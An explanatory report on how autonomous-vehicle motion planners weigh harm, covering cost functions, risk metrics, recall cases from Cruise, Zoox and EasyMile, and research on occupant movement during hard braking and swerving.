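# Harm-aware planning and side-effect objectives in autonomous vehicle motion planning

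## How does a motion planner choose a manoeuvre, and what harm can the choice itself cause?

A motion planner is the software in an automated vehicle that repeatedly chooses the path and speed the vehicle will follow over the next few seconds. Usually it keeps the vehicle in its lane, maintains a sensible gap, and slows for traffic lights. Occasionally the vehicle has to brake hard or swerve to avoid a collision, which can injure someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. Harm-aware planning research tries to make the planner account for such injuries. AI safety researchers call the more general problem "negative side effects", meaning unwanted effects of an agent's actions that its objective leaves out.

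### Between perception and control

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes the usual driving software as a chain of programs. Perception software turns sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, and prediction software estimates where other road users are heading. The planner uses both to work out a trajectory, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. A trajectory is a path with a time attached to every point, and therefore a speed, so hard and gentle braking can follow the same path but are different trajectories.

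*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers: route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning (how hard to brake and how sharply to steer).

The trajectory planner works in a loop. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), the planner uses predictions of how other road users will move to generate many candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle, the vehicle it controls. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity and keeps only those in the best non-empty level. It scores these, and the vehicle follows the best-scoring one for a single time step. The procedure then repeats from the new position, so the vehicle never drives most of each chosen trajectory.

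Sorting relies on constraints, limits that a trajectory must respect whatever its cost: it has to stay clear of obstacles, for instance, and the vehicle has to be physically capable of it. Scoring relies on an objective, or cost function, a formula that gives each candidate a number. The lowest number wins. The formula is usually a weighted sum,

J(u) = w₁J₁(u) + w₂J₂(u) + …

where u is the trajectory, each J measures something worth keeping small, and each w sets how much that thing matters. Geisslinger groups the common terms under safety, mobility, comfort and driveability. Comfort terms typically add up squared acceleration and squared jerk, jerk being the rate at which acceleration changes. Anything absent from both the constraints and the sum has no influence on the choice at all.

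### Sampling and optimisation

Planners differ in how they find the lowest-cost trajectory. A sampling planner generates many candidates and checks each one. The planner in *RACP* (2024) defines a range of end states by combining a speed choice (hold speed, accelerate or yield) with a lane choice (keep the lane, change it or nudge sideways within it). It draws a trajectory to each end state, discards those that the vehicle cannot drive or that hit something, and picks the lowest-cost trajectory that remains. Because a sampling planner only has to evaluate the cost of each candidate, its designers can use any cost formula, however awkward. But it cannot choose a good manoeuvre that is missing from its candidates.

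The other approach treats the steering and acceleration at each moment as unknowns and solves for them. In model predictive control, the solver minimises the total cost over a fixed number of future steps, subject to a model of how the vehicle moves, limits on the controls, and the requirement to stay in free space. The vehicle drives the first part of the solution, then the solver runs again over the same number of steps, starting from a later time.

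Typaldos, Papageorgiou and Papamichail (2021), in *Optimization-Based Path-Planning for Connected and non-Connected Automated Vehicles*, built a motorway planner of this type and tested it in a traffic simulator. It plans 8 seconds ahead in 32 steps of a quarter of a second. It replans once the vehicle has completed half the plan, or sooner if a nearby vehicle departs from its predicted course or a new one comes near. The objective has eight weighted terms: three for comfort, two for departures from the desired speeds, and one each for leaving the road, coming too close to other vehicles and rolling backwards. The designers set the weights by trial and error.

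The planner built by Typaldos and colleagues includes most of its safety requirements in the cost. The penalty for closeness to another vehicle never exceeds 1 and is multiplied by a weight of 15, so each step spent overlapping another car adds at most 15. Driving 23 km/h below the desired speed adds about 2 per step. One second of collision therefore costs at most 60, while eight seconds of slow driving costs about 65. Typaldos and colleagues report that in rare situations it did cost less to hit the vehicle in front and then drive at the desired speed for the rest of the horizon. They added an emergency rule for these cases. If a plan includes a crash, the software discards it, lowers the desired speed to just under that of the vehicle ahead, halves the horizon and solves again.

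Solvers of this kind produce smooth trajectories, but they improve on a starting guess and can get stuck near it. In the motorway planner, a guess that stayed in lane nearly always led to a solution that stayed in lane, even when changing lane would have met the planner's objective better. Typaldos and colleagues therefore run a coarse search first and use its result as the solver's starting guess. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this two-step approach as common practice. Some versions of model predictive control use sampling for the solving step itself. In *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025), for example, the planner tries many perturbed control sequences and weights them by how well they meet its objective.

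In commercial fleets, a learned model may supply the candidate trajectories. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a single model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then verifies, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Competitors increasingly rely on one end-to-end system instead, a trend that a Waymo vice president criticised in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A system that goes straight from camera images to steering may not have a written cost function to which an engineer could add a term for injured passengers. In that case, harms have to be weighed through training or by a check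 on the output.

### Measuring the danger

Risk, in this literature, is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity, meaning how badly people would be hurt. A 2% chance of a collision that would seriously injure one person in twenty is a risk of 0.001. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, use the general form, expected severity. They average over every position, heading and speed the other vehicle might have, and let severity depend on which parts of the two vehicles collide, such as the side or the front.

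The usual predictor of injury is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. A car that hits a wall at 40 km/h and stops has a delta-v of 40 km/h. If a loaded lorry hits a small car at that speed, the lorry barely slows and the car's velocity changes much more. Researchers often grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). MAIS3+ means that a person's worst injury is grade 3 (serious) or above. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted curves to US crash records that turn delta-v and the area of impact into a probability of MAIS3+, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for people without that protection. The second group overlaps heavily with what regulators call vulnerable road users. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, defines these in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as anyone who is not an occupant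 of a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, which includes motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs.

### Four kinds of secondary harm

Secondary harm is injury or damage that the vehicle's own manoeuvre causes while serving another purpose, such as avoiding a collision. It takes four main forms.

People inside the vehicle can be hurt without a crash. For example, if the car brakes hard for a dog, a passenger who has unbuckled to reach a bag on the floor can hit the seat in front head first.

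Braking can also cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. For example, the planner might order a full stop for a plastic bag that the perception software has misclassified as solid, with a delivery van ten metres behind. Rear-end crashes are the most frequent type on US roads. Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* that these crashes are rarely fatal, so most of their harm comes from injuries. An earlier study they review found that in rear-end crashes near intersections, the driver not at fault was clearly more likely than the at-fault driver to have a possible or evident injury.

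A manoeuvre can cause another road user to crash even if the automated car never touches them. For example, the car might swerve round an opening door, and a motorcyclist in the next lane might steer away from the car and hit a barrier. Under NHTSA's reporting rules, a vehicle is involved in a crash if its steering, braking or acceleration contributes to another vehicle's impact, even if nothing touches the first vehicle.

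Finally, the vehicle can cause further harm after a first impact. Many automated vehicles have a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over to the kerb, that brings them to a safe state when they cannot continue normally. Pulling over is sensible after scraping a bollard, but if the vehicle has knocked down a cyclist who is now lying under the front bumper, pulling over drags the cyclist along the road.

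Existing objectives account for these harms unevenly. The motorway planner keeps a safety zone around vehicles behind it as well as ahead, but it assumes that any vehicle without a radio link will hold its lane and speed, so it never predicts that the motorcyclist will steer into the barrier. Sampling many possible futures does not by itself solve this problem. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) optimises its trajectory against a set of sampled futures, but it generates them from past motion and the map before it decides what the ego vehicle will do. Testing has the same problem. Waymo's 2026 post rejects simple replay of recorded traffic as insufficient because the recorded vehicles do not react when the automated one swerves or brakes.

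A planner can also overlook harm to its own passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate risk from collisions alone, so only the comfort term in their objective accounts for violent braking. When no candidate trajectory reaches the top validity level, their software drops comfort and mobility and scores risk alone, with the intention of putting safety first. As a result, the objective ignores harm to a passenger thrown against a seat in the situations that call for the hardest braking.

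### The same three trajectories under two objectives

An invented example shows how strongly the choice of manoeuvre depends on which harms the planner counts. An automated car is travelling at 50 km/h with a passenger in the back and a van close behind. Another car starts to pull out of a driveway ahead and may not stop. The table gives the risk of each of the planner's three candidate manoeuvres, in expected MAIS3+ injuries per 10,000 such encounters. For instance, braking gently leaves a 6% chance of hitting the other car, and 2% of those collisions would cause a serious injury, which makes 12 in 10,000.

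| Trajectory | Collision with car ahead | Passenger hurt by the manoeuvre itself | Collision involving van behind | Cost: car ahead only | Cost: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 2 | 9 | 24 | 2 | 35 |
| Brake gently | 12 | 1 | 4 | 12 | **17** |
| Swerve | 1 | 14 | 10 | **1** | 25 |

If the objective counts only the car ahead, the swerve scores far better. Simulations also favour steering. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations at a T-junction, with varying speed, warning time and road grip. Strategies that included steering avoided the collision 81% of the time and cut the mean impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. Those are good reasons to steer, but neither measure accounts for passengers hurt by the swerve itself.

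When the objective also includes effects on the passenger and the van, gentle braking scores best, even though it is the most likely of the three manoeuvres to end in a collision with the car ahead. Swerving scores worse partly because the automated car had been blocking the van driver's view of the hazard, so when it moves aside, the van driver has very little time to react.

Gentle braking is not always best, however. Without the van, the totals are 11 for braking hard, 13 for braking gently and 15 for swerving, so braking hard is best. If the van stays but a pedestrian replaces the car ahead, and each collision with the pedestrian counts as five times as severe, the totals become 43, 65 and 29, and swerving is best again. This assumes that the next lane is empty, which the table does not account for. The totals also treat a serious injury as equally bad whoever suffers it, which is a moral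 choice that the arithmetic cannot justify.

### Why the planner has to accept some risk

All three rows of the table contain risk, and a planner cannot avoid it by refusing every trajectory that might hurt someone, because predictions are uncertain. Geisslinger and colleagues represent each road user's future position as a normal distribution around the most likely one, which never falls to zero at any distance. Every trajectory that passes near another person therefore has some probability of hitting them, however small. A planner that accepted only zero risk would reject every trajectory, and the vehicle would stay where it was. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A vehicle that freezes in a traffic lane can also cause harm, since others then have to brake or steer round it.

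The practical alternative is a limit above zero. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk and apply it to each manoeuvre. For example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the limit. The software may choose a manoeuvre that exceeds the limit only when every candidate does. Where to set the limit depends on how much danger a society will tolerate in return for mobility, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that question to public debate.

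Regulators have not asked for zero risk either. The draft global regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) requires systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. UN News (2026) reports that the UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk".

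## What has happened on the road when the protective action did the damage?

Automated vehicles have injured people through manoeuvres meant to be protective. In the five cases below, emergency stops threw a shuttle passenger and several test drivers around, road users ran into the back of robotaxis that had braked unnecessarily, and a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the road while pulling over after a collision. The evidence consists of case reports, mainly recall filings written by the companies and NHTSA's summaries of its investigations. The evidence on the test drivers comes from press accounts of workplace injury records.

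### Needless and justified braking

Braking is needless when the actual situation did not require it, or required less. Typically the software has misread an object or wrongly predicted where someone was going. Braking is justified when the danger was real and stopping hard was a reasonable response.

Needless braking and braking for a real danger can both injure a passenger or a motorcyclist behind, but they need different remedies. More accurate perception and prediction would reduce needless braking without making the car less ready to stop for real dangers. They would do little for a passenger who hits the seat in front when a child runs out and the car stops in time. Preventing that injury would require the planner to account for the likely injury when choosing how hard to brake, or a seat belt to hold the passenger in place.

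Whether a stop was necessary is often clear only afterwards. Suppose a planner brakes hard whenever it estimates a 5% chance of collision. Even if that estimate is right, 19 out of 20 such stops will look needless to an investigator. Engineers could make the car wait until the danger is more certain, but it would then brake too late to avoid some collisions. A needless stop therefore does not prove that the planner is faulty. In the Cruise and Zoox recalls, however, the companies traced the braking to specific, correctable mistakes.

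### An emergency stop at jogging pace

On 20 February 2020 a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped abruptly from 7.1 mph (about 11 km/h), and a passenger slid from her seat to the floor and suffered minor injuries. Smart Columbus (2020), the local programme behind the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the shuttle's steering. Duncan (2020) reported that the stop also threw the shuttle's safety operator across the cabin.

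The shuttle's French maker, EasyMile, told reporters that it had made an emergency stop as programmed, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Smart Columbus told the local broadcaster WOSU (2020) that the shuttles stop whenever current conditions differ from those defined in their rules. By this account, the decision to stop was not a malfunction, since the shuttle had drifted slightly and the drift triggered the stop. Some response was reasonable, but the stop was harder than it needed to be. A human driver who felt the steering drift at that speed would probably have corrected it or rolled to a halt.

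Five days later, NHTSA barred 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers, although they could still drive on public roads. The agency had direct authority over these shuttles because, as the Associated Press (2020) explained, a shuttle without a steering wheel or brake pedal needs an exemption from federal safety standards.

EasyMile and NHTSA then worked out conditions for returning the shuttles to service. Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* lists seat belts on every shuttle, extra signs, and an audio alert to remind passengers that the vehicle can stop suddenly. Operators were to have more safety training, an alternative manual remote control, and performance checks. The Associated Press also lists a ban on standing passengers and a software update to prevent the circumstances that had led to the stop in Columbus.

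Apart from the software update, most of these measures protect people during a sudden stop but don't make one less likely. Smart Columbus expected sudden stops to become rarer but not to end, because small or unseen objects, the distribution of weight on board and road conditions can also trigger them. EasyMile and NHTSA in effect accepted that the shuttle would sometimes brake too hard, and changed the cabin so fewer people would fall.

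### Braking with someone close behind

In August 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. NHTSA had been investigating since December 2022, after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly. All three cars had a safety driver at the wheel.

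Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes. The software could wrongly predict the path of a road user following closely, the sensors could lose precision because that road user was so near, or the software could react by mistake to a supposed danger ahead, unrelated to the road user behind.

Braking is usually the wrong response to someone closing in from behind. If a motorcycle is 10 metres behind a car and gaining on it at 5 metres per second, the rider has two seconds to steer round the car. If the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the rider has just over 1.2 seconds, and will spend much of that reacting.

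Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the fault. NHTSA counted ten crashes to which Cruise's vehicles had contributed, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise changed its perception, prediction and planning software, and NHTSA closed the investigation after seeing data on how much hard braking had decreased, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

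Cruise said it filed the recall to end the investigation, and it did not agree that a recall was necessary. It had told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly very rarely, and much less often than human drivers. That comparison is relevant but does not answer NHTSA's concern, because a car can do better than human drivers on this measure and still have a correctable fault that puts cyclists at risk. Harm also depends on when the car brakes, and Cruise's fault tended to appear when someone was close behind.

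Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two similar crashes four days apart in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. Zoox told NHTSA that its car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist who had been riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind the car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. Each motorcycle hit the back of the car, and NHTSA recorded minor injuries in both crashes.

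Shepardson and Sophia (2025) describe the two software faults that the company reported in its filing. The car could react overcautiously when the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. When a motorcyclist or cyclist approached rapidly from behind, it could predict a collision that was not going to happen.

The two faults call for different corrections. In Las Vegas the software misjudged the cyclist, and its braking hurt the motorcyclist behind. Better prediction of cyclists would have prevented the stop. An objective that counted the motorcyclist might also have helped, by making the planner brake more gently. In San Francisco the software misjudged the motorcyclist, and its braking helped cause the kind of collision it was meant to avoid. Adding the rider to the objective would not have been enough, because the planner was already responding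 to the rider. It also needed to predict how its own braking would change the outcome.

Zoox took interim measures the day after each crash. It updated the software in its test vehicles on 30 July 2024 and in its driverless robotaxis by 7 November. It also gave its safety drivers and remote operators further training, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). By the time Zoox filed the recall in March 2025, none of its vehicles still used the old software.

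Like Cruise, Zoox disagreed with the regulator. Its preliminary view was that neither fault was a defect, because the situations were unlikely to arise and the resulting harm was slight. That view is harder to accept because NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the investigation, that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, twice as many as Zoox described in its chronology. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injury. Four collisions are too few to establish that such crashes are usually mild, particularly when they involve people without a vehicle body to protect them.

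### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

The most serious injury in these cases came from a crash that a human driver started. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a pedestrian stopped partway across a street because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her.

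In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next from two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body resisted the movement enough to make the left front wheel spin. The software responded to the wheel slip by bringing the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact, still without recognising that someone was under it. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

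Cruise had programmed its cars to either pull over out of traffic or stay in place after a collision, depending on who was involved, which part of the car they had hit and how severe the impact seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over.

Several other weaknesses allowed the mistake to do harm:

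- The car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, which contributed to the wrong diagnosis.
- A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person.
- An error in the map meant that the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, as Cruise later acknowledged. Pulling over would have gained almost nothing even if the road had been clear.
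- Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, by which time it was already moving.

Koopman argues that the software had enough information to know that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, and that this alone should have kept the car still until a remote operator approved a move. The engineers Cruise hired conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and stopped to investigate. Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the intended end state, only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The term does not require anyone to show that reaching that stop is the least dangerous option.

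Cruise describes the first impact as unavoidable, but Koopman, citing the engineers' report, writes that the car would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The car had also tracked her and the Nissan on paths that could meet, without considering that they might collide. Both were failures to protect her. The dragging was secondary harm in the strict sense, because the car had already stopped and then injured her further by carrying out a safety manoeuvre. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Cruise attributes her injuries to the whole sequence of events, so its account does not distinguish the harm added by the pull-over.

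California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. In November it recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was with the update. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for a single car, but a large fleet can cover such distances quickly. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations (NHTSA, *Automated Driving System*, 2025).

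A similar problem appeared at Zoox in 2025. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* describes how a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco on 8 May and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles while it reviewed the incident and had a software update ready within a week.

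### Test drivers hurt without a crash

NHTSA's collision records are a poor guide to injuries inside a car that hits nothing. Some of these injuries appear in records that employers submit to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on such records for people who test cars for Waymo and Zoox. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) gives TechCrunch's breakdown for 2024 and 2025 as 16 injuries among Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox, a total of at most 24. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at 24 or more, so the exact figure is uncertain.

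Robotaxi test drivers have suffered whiplash, sprains and back pain, mostly from abrupt braking or swerving, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of these injuries in 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked. The reason it braked is unknown, so we cannot tell whether the stop was justified.

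Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that its modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something. The 2025 recall dealt with two specific situations, and other false detections can still trigger a hard stop, so the drivers' account does not show that the recall failed. But it suggests that engineers are removing the causes of needless braking one at a time, often after someone has been hurt.

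Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that the number of injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles. The increase therefore does not mean that each mile of testing has become more dangerous. The injury count also cannot be used to estimate the risk to passengers. Test drivers spend whole shifts in the car and often try out unfinished software, so they experience more hard stops than a passenger would. But they face forward and watch the road, while a passenger bent over a phone may be easier to injure.

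### What case reports cannot show

These cases show that protective manoeuvres can injure people and, in several instances, why they did, but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency would require a count of the injuries and a record of the miles driven, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

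The counts can also be too high or too low. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, removed hundreds of duplicates from the crash reports that operators had sent to NHTSA. They also dropped reports in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had taken place. This cleaning removed about a quarter of the reports, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Other incidents never reach the reports, such as one of the four collisions that NHTSA attributed to Zoox, which was outside the scope of the agency's reporting order.

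Companies can also leave out important facts. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before the company briefed NHTSA and other officials on the day after the San Francisco crash. In the briefings, Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found no proof that the company intended to mislead them. Even so, the regulators' initial understanding of the crash did not include the harm done by the car's safety manoeuvre.

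The largest gap in the evidence is how many people the same caution saved. When a car brakes hard and just misses a cyclist, there is usually no injury to report and no recall to file. NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise's software, but it selected them by measures such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. The ten crashes amount to about one for every 760 hard stops, which does not show whether the braking did more good than harm. If one stop in a hundred prevented a collision, the braking prevented about 76 collisions and contributed to ten. If only one in a thousand did, it prevented about eight, fewer than it contributed to. These estimates also treat all collisions as equally severe, although a bumped car is worth accepting to save a pedestrian's life.

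Crash rates for a whole fleet come closer to an answer, since they reflect both the collisions that braking prevents and those it causes. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do. But a fleet can crash less often overall and still injure people by braking needlessly. Crash rates also leave out injuries that happen without a collision, such as when a test driver hurts their back in a car that stops in time.

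## How badly can braking or swerving hurt the people inside without a crash?

Sudden braking and swerving can strain the neck and back, as the robotaxi test drivers' injuries show. Standing or unbelted passengers can fall at much lower decelerations. A hard manoeuvre also moves people out of the position the belts and airbags are designed for, so a crash that follows can injure them more.

Most of the evidence comes from volunteers in cars, in buses and on laboratory sleds. Researchers keep these tests below the level at which they expect injuries, so the results show how far people move and how hard their muscles work, but not how often people get hurt.

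### Braking with a seat belt on

When a car slows, the people inside keep moving forward until something holds them back. A seat belt restrains the pelvis and chest, but only the neck restrains the head, so the head swings forward after the torso starts to slow. This bends the neck, and then the head rebounds. Researchers measure the swing as head excursion, the distance the head travels relative to the car.

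Hwang and Kim (2024), in *Responses of Vehicular Occupants During Emergency Braking and Aggressive Lane-Change Maneuvers*, tested 27 volunteers in the front passenger seat of a minivan. The driver braked without warning from 50 km/h, and the deceleration reached 0.96 g. (One g is 9.8 m/s², about the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road.) With the backrest upright, the head moved 227 mm on average for men of medium build and 233 mm for small women, reaching its furthest point in about half a second. The volunteers' responses differed little. Hwang and Kim suspect that the seat belt stopped them before their muscles could have much effect.

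Tilting the backrest a further 20° raised the averages to 371 mm for the men and 282 mm for the women. The head still came closest to the dashboard in the upright seat, because it started further back when the seat was reclined. Reclined passengers kept moving for 1 to 1.5 seconds, and their movement varied more, because the belt held them less closely.

Ren, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Passenger muscle responses in emergency braking events with reclined seating*, tested seats that were reclined even further. They put five young men through 45 stops of about 1 g from 80 km/h. Average head excursion was 276 mm with the backrest at 25° from vertical, 452 mm at 45° and 565 mm at 65°. Every volunteer started with the most upright seat and finished with the most reclined one. Any practice effect would probably have reduced their movement, so the test order is unlikely to explain the increase.

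How far a person's head moves can differ widely from the average. In a volunteer study cited in *Effects of an integrated safety system for swivel seat arrangements*, peak head excursion ranged from 34 to 514 mm. Volunteers who expect no collision may also brace less than someone who sees a lorry ahead, although a robotaxi passenger may not be watching the road.

The seat belt is unlikely to cause injury at these decelerations. In Hwang and Kim's study, men in upright seats loaded the shoulder belt with about 280 newtons, less than a tenth of the force at which a modern belt starts to let out webbing to protect the ribs in a crash. The neck is more vulnerable, which is consistent with the whiplash and sprains in the test drivers' records.

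### Swerving

Seat belts are less effective at limiting sideways movement. Hwang and Kim's driver also made sudden lane changes at 70 km/h, with a peak sideways acceleration of 0.77 g. When the car moved left, the shoulder belt carried almost no load until the passenger had leaned as far as they would go.

Passengers' heads moved 81% further when the car swerved right, which pushed them towards the middle of the cabin, than when it swerved left and pushed them towards the door. Hwang and Kim think the volunteers held themselves away from the door. A sleeping passenger could not do that and might hit the window. Heads and chests moved 28% further sideways in the upright seat than in the reclined one, the opposite of what happened in braking.

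Children may move more than adults when a car swerves. *Age Differences in Occupant Motion during Simulated In-Vehicle Swerving Maneuvers* (Graci, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) reports on 17 boys and men who rode in the back of a car through a slalom at 65 km/h, with acceleration peaking at about 0.75 g. When the car threw them towards the door, the heads of the 10- to 12-year-olds moved 14 cm, compared with 8 cm for teenagers and 6 cm for adults. In the other direction, the age groups moved about equally far, but the children's neck and arm muscles worked harder.

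An earlier sled experiment had found the reverse, with children moving 8 cm towards the belt and teenagers 14 to 16 cm. The sled had no door or roof. Graci and colleagues suggest that these limit how far taller people can lean in a real car, so the age difference may be due as much to the cabin's shape as to children's control of their bodies.

### Sitting without a belt

Low-speed shuttles often carry people without belts. *Study of the Emergency Braking Test with an Autonomous Bus* (Fuentes del Toro, Santos-Cuadros and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on 18 unbelted volunteers in an EasyMile EZ10 shuttle. EasyMile also made the shuttle in the Columbus incident. The bus braked to a stop from 15 km/h at 4 m/s², once while the volunteer chatted to someone opposite and once while they looked down at a phone. Electrodes on the skin recorded activity in two neck muscles. The trapezius, at the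 back of the neck, acted first to resist the forward swing, and the sternocleidomastoid, at the front, followed as the head rebounded.

Fuentes del Toro and colleagues expected the phone to make things worse, but trapezius activity was more than a quarter lower with the phone, and the head bent less relative to the torso. The volunteers' heads were already bent forward, by up to 45° in many cases, and most people's heads and torsos then moved together. Fuentes del Toro and colleagues also note that neck muscles respond 30–50% less to a second or third jolt, so if the phone test usually came second, familiarity alone could account for the drop in muscle activity.

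The phone's sensor recorded peaks about 1.5 times the deceleration of the bus, and the peaks were probably higher at the head than at the hands. An unbelted passenger can therefore experience more deceleration than the limit set for the vehicle. Muscle signals were generally stronger in volunteers over 35, and roughly double on several measures, but strength is hard to compare between people because the researchers scaled each signal to that person's own average during the stop.

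From the same experiment, Fuentes del Toro and colleagues suggested that belts may increase neck strain at low speed, because a belt stops the torso while the head keeps moving. They had no belted group, so they relied on other researchers' tests for the comparison. Their unbelted volunteers' whole bodies also moved much further, and the same kind of movement put the Columbus passenger on the floor. Preventing such a fall would justify some extra strain on the neck.

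Braking can slide an unbelted passenger to the edge of the seat even at low speed. Suppose a shuttle travelling at 3.2 m/s (11.5 km/h) brakes at 5 m/s², and friction with the seat can slow the passenger at only 3 m/s² (both decelerations are assumed). Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the initial speed and a the deceleration, so the shuttle needs 1.0 m to stop and the passenger needs 1.7 m. She slides about 0.7 m relative to the shuttle, further than most seat cushions are deep, and is still moving at 1.3 m/s when the shuttle comes to rest.

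If the shuttle brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, friction slows the passenger along with it and she does not slide, but the shuttle needs one more metre to stop. If a pedestrian were standing just beyond the point where the harder braking would have stopped it, the shuttle would hit them at about 8 km/h.

How far she slides depends heavily on the seat. In the harder stop, she would slide 1.5 m on slippery plastic, where friction decelerates her at 2 m/s², but only 0.26 m on grippy fabric, where friction decelerates her at 4 m/s².

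### Standing passengers

Standing passengers lose their balance at decelerations that would not move a seated passenger. *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport* (Krašna, Keller and colleagues, 2021) tested 24 healthy volunteers standing on a moving platform without a handhold. In simulated braking that built up slowly to 1.0 m/s², 96% of those facing the direction of travel had to take at least one step, and 9% fell far enough for a safety harness to catch them.

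At 2.5 m/s², everyone had to step. The harness caught 11% while the deceleration was still building and 44% after it had peaked. These figures are probably too low, because six volunteers who had struggled with milder tests skipped the harder ones. The volunteers were also 34 years old on average, and older people tend to need several steps to recover, which takes them further across the cabin and closer to a pole or another passenger.

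Xu, Silvano and colleagues (2021) report in *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males* that earlier researchers recommended acceleration limits of 2.0 m/s² for people standing and holding a rail and 1.0 m/s² for people standing without holding on, and that ordinary buses often exceed both. Krašna and colleagues' results suggest that even the lower limit does not prevent every fall.

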